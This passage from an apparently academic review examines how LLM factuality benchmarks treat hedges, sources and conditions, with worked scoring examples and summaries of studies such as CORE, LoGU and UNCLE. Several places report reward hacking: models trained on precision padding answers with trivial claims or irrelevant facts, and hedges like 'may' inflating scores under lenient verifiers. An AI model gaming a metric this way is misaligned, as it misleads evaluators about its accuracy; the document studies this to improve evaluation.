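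The rewriting experiments by Wu and colleagues do not settle the question, because they cover only claims that a table or figure either supported or refuted. Strict and lenient verifiers agree on such claims, since both accept what the evidence establishes and reject what it contradicts. An experiment that distinguishes them would need hedged claims that the evidence neither establishes nor contradicts.

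### One answer, three scores

The extraction policy can change a factuality score by more than the difference between two models' scores. Suppose one model's answer contains ten claims. Six are unhedged, of which five are true, and four are hedged, of which two are true. A second model makes the same ten claims without hedges. Assume that the evidence confirms every true claim and does not address the false ones.

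| Treatment of the hedged claims | Cautious answer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor deletes the hedges | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Extractor discards the claims | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Extractor keeps the hedges, verifier is lenient | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.70 |

The unhedged answer scores 0.70 in all three cases because it has no hedges for the extractor to handle. The cautious answer gains nothing from its hedges if the extractor deletes them, 13 points if it discards the hedged claims, and 20 points if it keeps the hedges and the verifier is lenient.

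Keeping the hedges does not change the score if the verifier is strict, because the verifier would still find support for the two true guesses, reject the two false ones and return 0.70. A lenient verifier would also return 0.70 if the search found evidence against both false guesses. The figure of 0.90 therefore depends on the extractor, the verifier and the search results.

Discarding and lenient verification also reward different kinds of hedging. If the extractor discards hedged claims, the score is the precision of the unhedged claims alone, so a model would gain by hedging its likely errors but not, on average, by hedging at random. A lenient verifier rewards even indiscriminate hedging, since a model that hedged all ten claims in this example would score 1.0.

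The same arithmetic applies to hallucination rates. The cautious answer has an unsupported-claim rate of 30%, 17% or 10%, depending on the scoring policy. If a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, gives such a rate, readers also need to know how the extractor handled hedges and what the verifier accepted as support. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a lower rate reflects better knowledge, more hedging or a different scoring policy.

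### Scores that reward more supported claims

SAFE and VeriScore combine factual precision with recall, which rises with the number of supported claims up to a target, *K*. Let *P* be factual precision and *S* the number of supported claims. Then:

> recall *R* = the smaller of *S* ÷ *K* and 1
>
> F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

For each type of task, Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims the extractor found per response. *K* ranged from 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers.

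The table applies the formula to the ten-claim answer with two possible targets.

| Treatment of the hedged claims | F1 with *K* = 5 | F1 with *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor deletes the hedges | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Extractor discards the claims | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Extractor keeps the hedges, verifier is lenient | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Rival, under any policy | 0.82 | 0.70 |

With a target of ten, discarding the hedged claims puts the cautious answer at a disadvantage instead of an advantage. Its precision is still higher than the rival's, but it has only five supported claims to the rival's seven, because its two correct guesses are no longer counted. In this example, discarding helps the cautious answer for targets up to six and hurts it from seven upwards. Since *K* reflects the typical number of claims in a response, a target near ten is more realistic for answers of this length.

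If the extractor discards hedged claims from every model's responses, the median used as the target also falls, which reduces the penalty for a cautious model. The size of the reduction depends on how much the other models in the comparison hedge, so the same answer could receive a different F1 score in a different group of models.

### Whether hedges should earn credit

One argument for scoring hedged claims as if they were unhedged is that readers may remember a claim but forget that it was hedged. Someone who reads that Marsh probably designed the bridge might later repeat that she designed it. If this happens often, a false hedged claim does nearly as much harm as a false unhedged one, and the score should count it as an error.

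Another argument against giving credit for hedges is that it would encourage empty ones. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could exceed 80% precision without conveying any substantial knowledge. In its simplest example, a biography of Joe Biden earns a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. A lenient verifier would let a model raise its score in a similar way, by adding "may" to any statement that the evidence was unlikely to contradict.

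Training can make models exploit such weaknesses. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding a model only for precision raised its precision by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred its answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. The paper attributes this partly to the answers including facts that were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision. The experiment did not concern hedges, but it shows why a useful measure of factuality may be a poor training target.

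CORE filters claims between extraction and verification. It removes claims that follow from other selected claims, and when selecting, it gives more weight to claims that are hard to predict from commonplaces such as "this person exists". The filter would prevent an answer from earning credit for both "Marsh designed the bridge" and "Marsh may have designed the bridge", because the first entails the second.

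CORE would not prevent an answer from listing five people who may each have designed the bridge, since none of those claims entails another. Jiang and colleagues do consider unhedged alternatives, using the example of an answer that claims a coin lands heads, lands tails, and lands both heads and tails. CORE's weighting selects the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0 instead of 50%. Adding "may" removes this protection, because it is true that the coin may land heads and may land tails.

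The filter can also remove claims that have lost their hedges. CORE requires a chosen share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from, and "Marsh designed the bridge" does not follow from "Marsh probably designed the bridge". If the required share were 100% and the entailment model detected the missing hedge, CORE would remove the claim. The cautious ten-claim answer would then score 0.83 instead of 0.70, the same as if the extractor had discarded the hedged claims.

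*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalises hedging directly. Its judging model treats a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite statement, so "possibly red" is wrong for an awning that is clearly red. The method also lowers the reward when a caption contains too many phrases such as "possibly", "might be" or "A or B":

> new reward = old reward × exp(−*c* × excess phrases)

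The excess is the number of such phrases above an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and *c* sets the size of the penalty. With invented values of 0.1 for *c* and 2 for the allowance, a caption with five such phrases would keep about 74% of its reward. The formula counts these phrases whether or not they are justified, so an honest description of a blurred photograph could also lose reward.

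The tie at 0.70 is a reason to keep hedges. If the extractor deletes every hedge, a model that hedges its guesses scores the same as one that presents them as facts, so training on that score does not reward hedging. This matters only if hedges help readers, and an experiment with 210 participants provides some evidence that they can.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed participants recordings of dialogues in which a person told an AI system which puzzle piece to place. The participants judged whether the system had chosen the right piece and whether they would accept the move. One group saw messages in which the system described the chosen piece precisely. Another group saw the same descriptions, but the researchers had added hedges to some of the messages about wrong moves and to none of those about correct moves.

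Participants accepted 34% of wrong moves with hedges and 59% of the same moves without them. They accepted 74% of correct moves in the group with hedges and 79% in the group without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants therefore used the hedges to reject errors without becoming much more suspicious of correct moves.

The results were less encouraging when Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged correct moves fell from 87% to 49%, although the researchers did not test that drop separately for significance. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which was not significant. A score that credits every hedge equally would also credit hedges that lead readers to reject correct information.

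The study also gives some support to the case for deleting hedges, since participants still accepted 34% of the wrong moves that carried a hedge, compared with 59% of those that did not. If acceptance is a rough measure of harm, a hedged error did about 58% as much harm as an unhedged one. The error counts in full if the hedge is deleted, but a lenient verifier may not count it at all if the hedge is kept. The exact ratio may not apply to factual answers, because participants stated what they would do about puzzle pieces. The study also did not test whether people later remember a hedged fact as a certain one.

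Much of the dispute depends on whose uncertainty a hedge describes. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the captioning model and the judge have the same image, so the judge can reasonably call a hedge unnecessary. But a model that answers from memory may be unsure who designed a bridge even when archival records identify the designer. If it writes "Marsh probably designed the bridge", the hedge accurately describes the model's uncertainty but wrongly implies that the evidence is inconclusive.

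*LoGU* (2024), a study of uncertainty in long answers, scores hedged statements by whether the model knows the fact in question. It asks the model a short question about that fact and counts the hedge as justified if the model answers incorrectly. It reports this score separately from the accuracy of unhedged claims, so empty hedges cannot raise factual accuracy, but the model still gets credit for recognising what it does not know. However, a lucky guess on the short question would make a justified hedge look unjustified.

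### Training a model to be cautious

How a factuality score treats hedges matters most when developers use the score to train a model to be cautious. Luo, Peng and colleagues did this in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), with models that write out their reasoning before answering. They used VeriScore to check each reasoning step and labelled it reliable or unreliable according to the share of its claims that a web search supported. They then had GPT-5 revise the final answer, with instructions to "downweight, soften, or omit" content from unreliable steps and to use content from reliable steps without hedging. They trained their models on the revised answers.

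In a sample of 1,000 answers, the revision raised the average factuality score from 67.79% to 79.80%. Omitting false claims would raise the score, but softening them would do so only if VeriScore's extractor discarded the softened claims or its verifier accepted them. If the extractor deleted the new hedges, softening would have no effect on the score. Luo and colleagues describe VeriScore's extraction and verification steps but not how either step treats softened statements, and VeriScore's prompt has no rule for "probably".

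The results after training suggest that omission was important. For Qwen3-8B, training on the revised answers raised average precision from 60.2% to 70.8%, lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%, and raised the combined score from 65.6% to 69.1%. The full method also made this model's answers 63% shorter. Adding hedges would not shorten an answer, so most of the reduction must come from leaving material out.

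Strict factuality training is known to shorten answers. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, warns that a model may write less to avoid strict penalties for unsupported claims. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a baseline that taught Qwen3-8B to decline questions lowered its combined score to 30.2%, because VeriScore gives no credit for a refusal. If a score also gave no credit for a justified hedge, the model's only safe option when unsure of a claim would be to leave it out.

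The extraction policy can affect the training data as well as the final score. Suppose a reasoning step reads "Maybe Elena Marsh designed it". If the extractor deletes "maybe" and the search confirms that Marsh was the designer, the step counts as reliable, and GPT-5 must use the content without a hedge. The model then learns to state a tentative thought as fact. If the extractor finds no verifiable claim in the step, the step counts as non-verifiable, and GPT-5 may not base any factual statement on it.

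Luo and colleagues do not report how often either outcome occurred. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for expressions of uncertainty in long answers, notes more broadly that factuality studies, including those that introduced FActScore and VeriScore, do not examine whether such expressions are accurate. For Luo and colleagues' method, a researcher could first count the hedges in a sample of reasoning steps and revised answers and then check what VeriScore's extractor does with each one.

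## Effects on measured calibration

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true. Calibration is how closely the confidence expressed in the claims matches the share that are true. If a model is well calibrated, about 60% of the claims it presents as 60% likely are true. Answers express confidence in words mainly through hedges, so an extractor that removes or copies hedges can change a model's measured calibration even if it leaves the rest of the answer unchanged.

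### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, sorts the claims into bins of similar confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true. ECE is the average of these gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

> ECE = sum over all bins of (claims in the bin ÷ all claims) × |share true in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

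*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula with 10 or 20 bins. It also warns that a model that attached its average accuracy to every claim would have an ECE of 0, even though its confidence would not help a reader tell likely errors from likely truths.

The Brier score does penalise that lack of information. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* in each claim and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

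> Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. With a confidence of 0.95, a true claim contributes 0.0025 and a false one 0.9025. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. If a claim has a 60% chance of being true, the expected score is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.60 and 0.3625 at 0.95.

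### Turning a hedge into a number

Both measures need numerical probabilities, but most hedges are words like "probably" rather than statements like "I am 75% sure". Band and colleagues gave Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, a short list of phrases with probabilities from a 1990 study of human readers. Claude 2 then estimated probabilities for phrases not on the list.

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) had Google's Gemini Ultra estimate how likely a statement is to be true from the wording of the answer alone. In one example from their prompt, "I think" corresponds to 0.8. To test the method, they added hedges to 100 answers and found that Gemini's average score for each hedge generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret such phrases.

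An average doesn't show how much readers disagree. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore represent each hedge by a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Its mean is the typical interpretation, and its concentration shows how closely readers agree. In one of their tests, the average concentration ranged from 1.0 to 25.8 across groups of responses. For a phrase with a mean of 0.60, these values correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.09. Replacing the phrase with 0.60 would hide wide disagreement at the lower concentration but would be reasonable at the higher one.

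Yeh and colleagues used language models as the readers for their list of hedges. One model rewrote a set of unverifiable statements to include each hedge, and several others rated the confidence of each rewritten statement three times. The spread shows how much ratings vary between models and between repeated ratings by the same model, which may differ from how much they vary among people.

The number could instead represent the model's confidence when it uses a hedge. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) studied this in 13 models on 11 datasets. It averaged the model's confidence across the sentences containing each hedge, estimating that confidence from how consistently the model repeated the statement when it answered the same question again.

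They then used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. Depending on the model, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 for sentences from the same dataset and between 0.12 and 0.29 for sentences from a different one. A fixed value for "probably" would therefore be less accurate on unfamiliar subjects, even for a single model.

Most models ranked hedges fairly consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from including "no hedge" in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan removed it, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but did not fall for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For models like the first two, an extractor that deletes a hedge probably loses more information about the model's confidence than one that replaces it with a different hedge.

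### One hundred claims under four policies

Suppose a model's answers contain 100 claims. Sixty are unhedged, which a reader takes as 95% certain, and 57 of them are true. The other 40 contain "probably", which the reader takes as 60% certain, and 24 of them are true. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 57 is 95% of 60 and 24 is 60% of 40. The table shows what an evaluator would measure after four kinds of extraction.

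| Extractor's treatment of hedges | Confidence and share true | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 60 claims at 0.95, 95% true; 40 at 0.60, 60% true | 0 | 0.1245 |
| Deletes them | 100 claims at 0.95, 81% true | 0.14 | 0.1735 |
| Discards the hedged claims | 60 claims at 0.95, 95% true | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Copies them onto every claim | 100 claims at 0.60, 81% true | 0.21 | 0.1980 |

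Deleting the hedges makes a cautious model look overconfident. Its measured calibration is then the same as that of a model that states all 100 claims without hedges, and the two would also have the same factual precision.

Adjusting the confidence afterwards only partly corrects for the lost hedges. If the evaluator noticed the overconfidence and lowered the confidence in every claim to 0.81, the ECE would return to 0, but the Brier score would be 0.1539, still worse than the original 0.1245, because the evaluator can no longer tell which 40 claims were more doubtful.

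An extractor that deletes only some hedges causes a proportionally smaller error. If the deletions are unrelated to whether the claims are true, then in this example:

> ECE = share of claims with a hedge × share of hedges deleted × (0.95 − 0.60)

If 40% of claims are hedged and extraction deletes 30% of the hedges, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.35, or 0.042. An evaluator could easily mistake an error of that size for a small fault in the model.

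The ECE also depends on how the reader converts words to numbers. If the reader took "probably" as 0.70 instead of 0.60, the faithful list would have an ECE of 0.04. If the reader kept "probably" at 0.60 but took flat assertions as fully certain, the ECE would be 0.03 for the faithful list and 0.19 for the flattened one. In this example, deleting the hedges changes the ECE more than either change of interpretation does.

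Discarding the hedged claims leaves the ECE at 0 and improves the Brier score to 0.0475. The score improves because it covers only the 60 easier claims, not because the model's forecasts are better. It also no longer reflects the model's success in identifying the 40 claims that were more likely to be wrong. An evaluator who compared two models this way would be scoring them on different selections of their claims.

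Sources and conditions express no particular probability, so they do not fit this calculation. But if an extractor removes them, the evaluator will treat the claims as unqualified assertions and assign them a confidence the writer never expressed.

### When extraction hides poor calibration

Deleting hedges can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose that 38, instead of 24, of the 40 hedged claims were true. The model would be hedging too much, and the faithful list would have an ECE of 0.14 because claims read as 60% likely were true 95% of the time. Deleting the hedges would put all 100 claims at 0.95, with 95 of them true, and the ECE would be 0.

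Discarding hedged claims hides errors in the opposite direction. If only 4 of the 40 hedged claims were true, "probably" would still be far too confident, and the faithful list would have an ECE of 0.20. After discarding the hedged claims, the evaluator would see only the 60 well-calibrated claims and measure an ECE of 0.

A misplaced disclaimer can have a larger effect. Suppose another model's output opens with "Some of this may be wrong" and then makes 100 flat claims, of which 60 are true. If a reader takes each claim as 95% certain, the ECE is 0.35 and the Brier score is 0.3625. If the extractor copies the disclaimer onto every claim and the reader takes each one as 60% certain, the ECE drops to 0 and a badly overconfident model looks perfectly calibrated.

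The Brier score also improves, but only to 0.24, because the claims all have the same confidence and a reader still cannot tell which are likely to be false. The confidence of 0.60 matches the share of true claims only by coincidence. If 90 of the 100 claims had been true, copying the disclaimer would have raised the ECE from 0.05 to 0.30.

An ECE of 0 would be correct only if the disclaimer applied to every claim, so the evaluator must determine which claims it covers before interpreting the calibration error.

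### Separating the assertion from its decisiveness

Yona and colleagues' method shows that an evaluator can remove a claim's hedge and still keep the information it conveyed. Their prompt extracts a bare assertion and returns the estimate described above as a separate decisiveness score. From "I think JJ officially becomes a profiler in Criminal Minds season 6, episode 2", it extracts the statement without "I think" and records the doubt as a score of 0.8.

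Yona and colleagues compare decisiveness with the model's own confidence, not with the truth. For an answer that contains *n* assertions:

> faithfulness = 1 − (1 ÷ *n*) × sum of |decisiveness − confidence|

The highest possible faithfulness score is 1. Both an unnecessary hedge and a missing one lower the score. To estimate confidence, the researchers ask the model the same question 20 more times and calculate the share of new answers that do not contradict the assertion. An assertion with a decisiveness of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.6 has a faithfulness of 1. If an extractor deleted the hedge and the evaluator then set decisiveness to 1, faithfulness would fall to 0.6.

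One study tested five models from OpenAI and Google on two sets of short factual questions. To compare models fairly, it averaged faithfulness over equally weighted levels of confidence, so a model that always answers decisively scores about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models used no hedges and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The highest score was 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on one of the two sets when the prompt asked it to hedge uncertain answers.

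Yona and colleagues give two reasons for comparing hedges with the model's confidence rather than with the truth. First, a model that cannot distinguish its true statements from its false ones could be calibrated only by hedging all of them equally, which is the uninformative case that Band and colleagues warn about. Second, a model trained on conspiracy theories may be confident in a falsehood, so hedging to match the facts would misrepresent its confidence.

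A reader deciding whether to rely on a claim needs to know how likely it is to be true, and a faithful report of confidence does not help if that confidence is misplaced. The two measures therefore assess different things, although a deleted hedge can distort either one.

The experiments used short answers that usually contained one assertion. In a long answer, the judge would also have to decide which hedges apply to which assertions. The definition makes decisiveness depend on the entire answer, so a judge could take an opening disclaimer into account.

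### Measuring what a reader learns

Band and colleagues avoid claim extraction in their main test. They define a model as linguistically calibrated if a reader of its answer can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. In the test, the model writes a paragraph, and a person or another language model reads it and assigns probabilities to possible answers to a question. The researchers instruct readers to ignore what they already know about the answer.

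This method uses the whole text, so a reader can notice a disclaimer in the first sentence or a source named several sentences earlier. However, it measures only what the reader learns about one question. A paragraph could be well calibrated on that question and still contain several overconfident statements elsewhere.

Band and colleagues used the same idea to train Meta's open model Llama 2 7B. They sampled many answers to each prompt and had another model summarise them, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They trained Llama to write such summaries, then rewarded it when a simulated reader assigned a high probability to the correct answer. Calibration improved on the trivia questions used in training and on scientific questions from other datasets.

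A separate test on biographies of 500 people did use claim extraction. Claude 2 split the text into claims and removed the subjective ones. The researchers assigned each remaining claim a confidence and checked it against Wikipedia. The trained models were better calibrated and made more accurate claims than the comparison models that did not express confidence. Band and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy gain to a higher share of less precise claims.

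Copying an exact probability to each part of a split statement, an error described earlier, could distort measured calibration. In one published example, the model writes that it is 75% confident that Rory Byrne worked as a chief designer for Formula 1 teams "like Ferrari and McLaren". An extractor might split this into two claims at 0.75 each. No one appears to have measured how much of a reported calibration error comes from such splits.

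### Counting uncertain claims separately

*LoGU* and *UNCLE* do not assign probabilities to hedges. They divide statements into correct, incorrect and uncertain ones, and calculate factual accuracy from the first two groups only:

> factual accuracy = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

Both also report uncertain accuracy, the separate score for justified hedges. In the 100-claim example, factual accuracy would be 57 ÷ 60, or 95%, the same as if the extractor had discarded the 40 hedged claims, but uncertain accuracy would still cover those claims.

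*LoGU* trains models to express uncertainty. It splits an answer into claims, checks them with FActScore, and rewrites some of the false ones as admissions of ignorance, such as "I am not sure when [a person] was born." Another model reassembles the claims into an answer. The model being trained first learns to imitate these answers, then to prefer them to versions with misplaced uncertainty.

The table shows average results per answer for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on two of the three datasets.

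| | Biographies, before | Biographies, after | LongFact, before | LongFact, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 17.7 | 12.3 | 28.4 | 21.8 |
| Incorrect claims | 27.9 | 6.54 | 4.55 | 2.09 |
| Uncertain claims | Not counted | 6.32 | Not counted | 5.35 |
| Factual accuracy | 38.8% | 65.4% | 86.2% | 91.3% |

On biographies, the model removed far more incorrect claims than correct ones. On LongFact, it made 2.5 fewer incorrect claims per answer but 6.6 fewer correct ones. Its uncertain accuracy was 54.6% on LongFact, compared with 80.7% on biographies. The factual accuracy of the second model tested, Llama3-8B, rose from 51.9% to 71.4% on biographies.

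These scores depend on identifying uncertain statements before calculating factual accuracy. If an extractor treated the 6.32 uncertain statements per biography as ordinary claims, and the verifier found no support for any of them, factual accuracy would fall from 65.4% to about 49% (12.3 ÷ 25.16), and most of the measured improvement would disappear.

*UNCLE* reduces this risk by not extracting claims. The model being tested writes a paragraph covering specified details, such as a film's director and running time, each with a known correct answer. A judging model reads the whole paragraph and labels each detail correct, incorrect or uncertain. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with 95% of its labels for long answers. The benchmark has almost 4,000 long questions about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and more than 20,000 short questions about individual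 details.

*UNCLE* tests what a model knows by asking it each short question five times, and counts a detail as unknown only if all five answers are wrong. Ten models then wrote long answers, with instructions to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. They did so for only 0.8% to 6% of the unknown details.

Training Llama3-8B on long answers increased the share of unknown details it expressed with uncertainty from 1.1% to 40.7%, but reduced the share of known details it stated correctly from 81.6% to 57.6%. The share of all details it handled appropriately hardly changed, rising from 50.7% to 51.1%.

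Uncertain accuracy does not measure calibration. In the 100-claim example, 60% of the hedged claims are true, as "probably" suggests. If the model gave the same answers to *LoGU*'s short questions, 24 of its hedged answers would be right and 16 wrong, so its uncertain accuracy would be 40%. *UNCLE* is stricter. If a model had a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, all five attempts would fail only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so nearly every justified "probably" would count as unnecessary.

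Both methods treat uncertainty as either present or absent. This works well for "I do not know", which makes no guess that could be true or false. It works less well for "Elena Marsh probably designed the bridge", which expresses doubt but still favours an answer. *UNCLE* acknowledges that its binary labels cannot be used to compute expected calibration error (ECE).

### Confidence estimated from repeated answers

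Other methods ignore how confident an answer sounds and estimate confidence by asking the model again. If most of the new answers agree with a claim, the claim receives a high score. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, describe the basic version:

> confidence in a claim = number of sampled answers that entail it ÷ number of sampled answers

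A model whose output contains no hedges can have well-calibrated scores on this measure, because the scores come from the evaluator's calculation and not from the model's wording. Well-calibrated scores therefore do not show that readers can tell from the output when the model's uncertainty is high.

Deleting hedges can still affect the scores, because the method compares an extracted claim with sampled answers that may be hedged. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to score the match. One uses the probability that a sampled answer entails the claim, and another the probability that it does not contradict the claim.

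Suppose the model answers ten more times. Six answers state that Elena Marsh designed the bridge, three say she probably did, and one names somebody else. The table assumes a judge that notices every hedge and accepts that a flat assertion entails the same statement with "probably" added.

| Extracted claim | Share of answers that entail it | Share that do not contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Elena Marsh designed the bridge. | 0.6 | 0.9 |
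| Elena Marsh probably designed the bridge. | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Deleting the hedge lowers the estimated confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 with the entailment score but makes no difference with the contradiction score. A judge that overlooked hedges would give 0.9 in all four cells.

Neither score works well when every sampled answer contains the same hedge. No answer entails the flat claim, so its entailment score is 0, and no answer contradicts it, so its contradiction score is 1. If this happened to all 40 hedged claims in the main example, and the other 60 scored 0.95, the ECE would be 0.24 with entailment and 0.16 with contradiction, even though the 60% confidence the model expressed with "probably" was perfectly calibrated.

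Bouchard and colleagues also test a score that compares entailment with contradiction and leaves out the probability that the answer does neither:

> score = entailment ÷ (entailment + contradiction)

Dividing the entailment probability by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities can give an unstable score for hedged answers. If the judging model assigns 0.10 to entailment, 0.02 to contradiction and the rest to neither, the score is 0.83. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it is 0.17. In one set of experiments, plain entailment between claims and whole answers did as well as or better than more complex methods, but the experiments covered claims in general and do not show which score is best for claims that have lost a hedge.

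Keeping the hedge in the claim causes a different problem. If all ten answers contain "probably", the claim "Marsh probably designed the bridge" has an entailment score of 1. This score reflects how consistently the model hedges, not its confidence that Marsh designed the bridge. An evaluator who compared the score with whether she designed it would wrongly conclude that the model was overconfident.

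Another method turns each claim into a question, such as "Who designed the bridge?", and measures how consistently the model answers it. The question is the same whether or not the extractor kept "probably", so a deleted hedge has less effect. Yona and colleagues also reduce this effect by removing hedges from both the original answer and the new ones, so "I think he was born in 1961" counts as fully agreeing with "He was born in 1961".

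But removing hedges from the new answers also discards evidence of doubt. A model that says "I think he was born in 1961" all 20 times has a confidence of 1, so its hedge counts as unnecessary. Refusals cause a similar problem, because the contradiction-checking prompt treats an evasive answer as consistent with everything. If a model gave the same date 5 times and declined to answer 15 times, its confidence would also be 1.

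### Replacing hedges with less specific claims

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme make claims less specific instead of hedging them. They argue that people may not know what probability "likely" expresses, and that even "an 80% chance" could describe either the model's confidence or the actual chance of being right. They also note that it is unclear how later steps, such as evaluation, should treat a hedged assertion.

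Their method samples many answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. It starts with the most common answer, adds other answers that are close to it, and has a language model write a claim that covers the whole set. If the samples gave 1931, 1930 and 1932 as the year the bridge was completed, the new claim might be "The bridge was completed in the early 1930s". The researchers use questions with known answers to work out how wide the set must be to keep the rate of false claims below a chosen limit.

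This moves the uncertainty from the speaker's commitment to the content of the claim. "In the early 1930s" is already a flat assertion, so an extractor has no hedge to delete. The extractor could still make the date more precise, but only by adding information.

The method makes answers less informative. Jiang and his co-authors use an accuracy measure that does not penalise general claims, so an answer can score higher by saying less. The method works better for dates and places, which have natural ranges, than for a question such as who designed a bridge. If the samples named Elena Marsh six times and two unrelated engineers twice each, a claim that covered all three might be only that an engineer designed the bridge, and the reader would lose the model's best guess.

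## Ways to keep hedges and sources attached to claims

Making a claim less specific avoids the need for a hedge. A developer can also leave the hedge in the answer and change the later steps to preserve it. The extractor can keep the qualifying words in the claim or store them in separate fields, or the verifier can receive the original sentence with the claim.

### Keeping the words in the claim

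The simplest repair is an instruction to the extractor. Claimify's prompt already requires the extractor to keep the speaker of an attributed statement, and *CREDENCE*'s requires it to keep modality and the reporting verb. A fuller instruction would also name hedges and conditions. An extractor that followed it would produce the faithful list from the bridge answer. Each claim would still be one sentence, so the form of the verifier's input would not change, but the verifier would still need a rule for what supports "probably".

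Longer claims are also less atomic, meaning each contains more than one piece of information. Liu and colleagues criticize VeriScore for this because one wrong modifier makes the whole claim count as unsupported. If a claim correctly reports that two workers died but gives the wrong year, the answer gets no credit for the correct death toll.

They measured something close to this drawback with their own system, TriQua, which normally scores a core statement and each of its modifiers separately. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points on average, depending on the language model it used. When it scored each statement and its modifiers as one claim, the average difference was 1.0 to 1.8 points larger. The human scores counted atomic facts, which favours a method that counts small pieces, and they report no separate figure for hedges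 or sources.

A longer claim may also be a worse search query. A search for "According to a local newspaper, two workers died during construction of the bridge" could return pages about newspapers. TriQua's biography test provides little evidence about this risk, because it searched only the Wikipedia article on each person. Liu and colleagues leave the effect on open-domain search to further study.

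### A record with separate fields

The extractor can instead write the content as a plain statement and put everything else in fields of its own. The bridge answer would become this record:

| Content | Source | Certainty | Polarity | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge was completed in 1931. | Writer | Certain | Positive | None |
| Elena Marsh designed the bridge. | Writer | Probable | Positive | None |
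| Two workers died during construction of the bridge. | A local newspaper | Certain | Positive | None |
| The span of the bridge is 310 metres. | Writer | Certain | Positive | The 1928 survey is accurate. |
| The writer found out who paid for the bridge. | Writer | Certain | Negative | None |

The content column is misleading when read alone, because its second, third and fourth rows match the flattened list and its last row is the opposite of what the writer said. The record therefore helps only if each later step reads the right fields.

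| Step | Fields it should read |
|---|---|
| Search | Content, plus the source or condition if the verifier has to check it |
| Verifier | Content, source, polarity and condition |
| Factual precision | The verdict, certainty, source and condition |
| Calibration | The verdict and certainty, for unconditional claims in the writer's own name |
| Display to a reader | All five, rebuilt into a sentence |

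The verifier can decide whether Marsh designed the bridge without the certainty field. The scoring step can then compare its verdict with "probable", much as Yona and colleagues score decisiveness separately from the assertion. In the earlier 100-claim example, the evaluator could report that 57 of 60 unhedged claims and 24 of 40 hedged ones were true, instead of choosing between a strict and a lenient verifier. If the evaluator also wants to know whether a hedge matches the evidence, the verifier must report how conclusive the evidence is.

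With the source field, an evaluator can judge separately whether the newspaper reported the deaths and whether they happened, and could publish both verdicts. For the conditional row, the verifier should check whether a span of 310 metres follows if the survey is accurate, and the evaluator should not score the survey's accuracy as something the writer asserted.

No one appears to have tested a record with all five fields on language model answers. The evidence comes from systems that use some of those fields.

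### FactBank, OLLIE and MinIE

Researchers recorded certainty, polarity and source separately long before they evaluated chatbots. *FactBank 1.0* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009) labels the events mentioned in 208 news reports, which contain over 77,000 words and punctuation marks, using notation that Goldin and colleagues later borrowed for parliamentary debates. *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) divides the annotation into three tasks: finding the words that introduce a source, identifying the sources, and assigning the factuality values. Agreement on the values was high, with a kappa of 0.81.

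In the *FactBank 1.0 Corpus documentation* (2009), Saurí and Pustejovsky call factuality "a matter of perspective", and one event can have a different value for each source. In the bridge record, the deaths would need a second row with the writer as the source and "underspecified" as the value. The five-row version omits that row, so a program could mistake the newspaper's certainty for the writer's.

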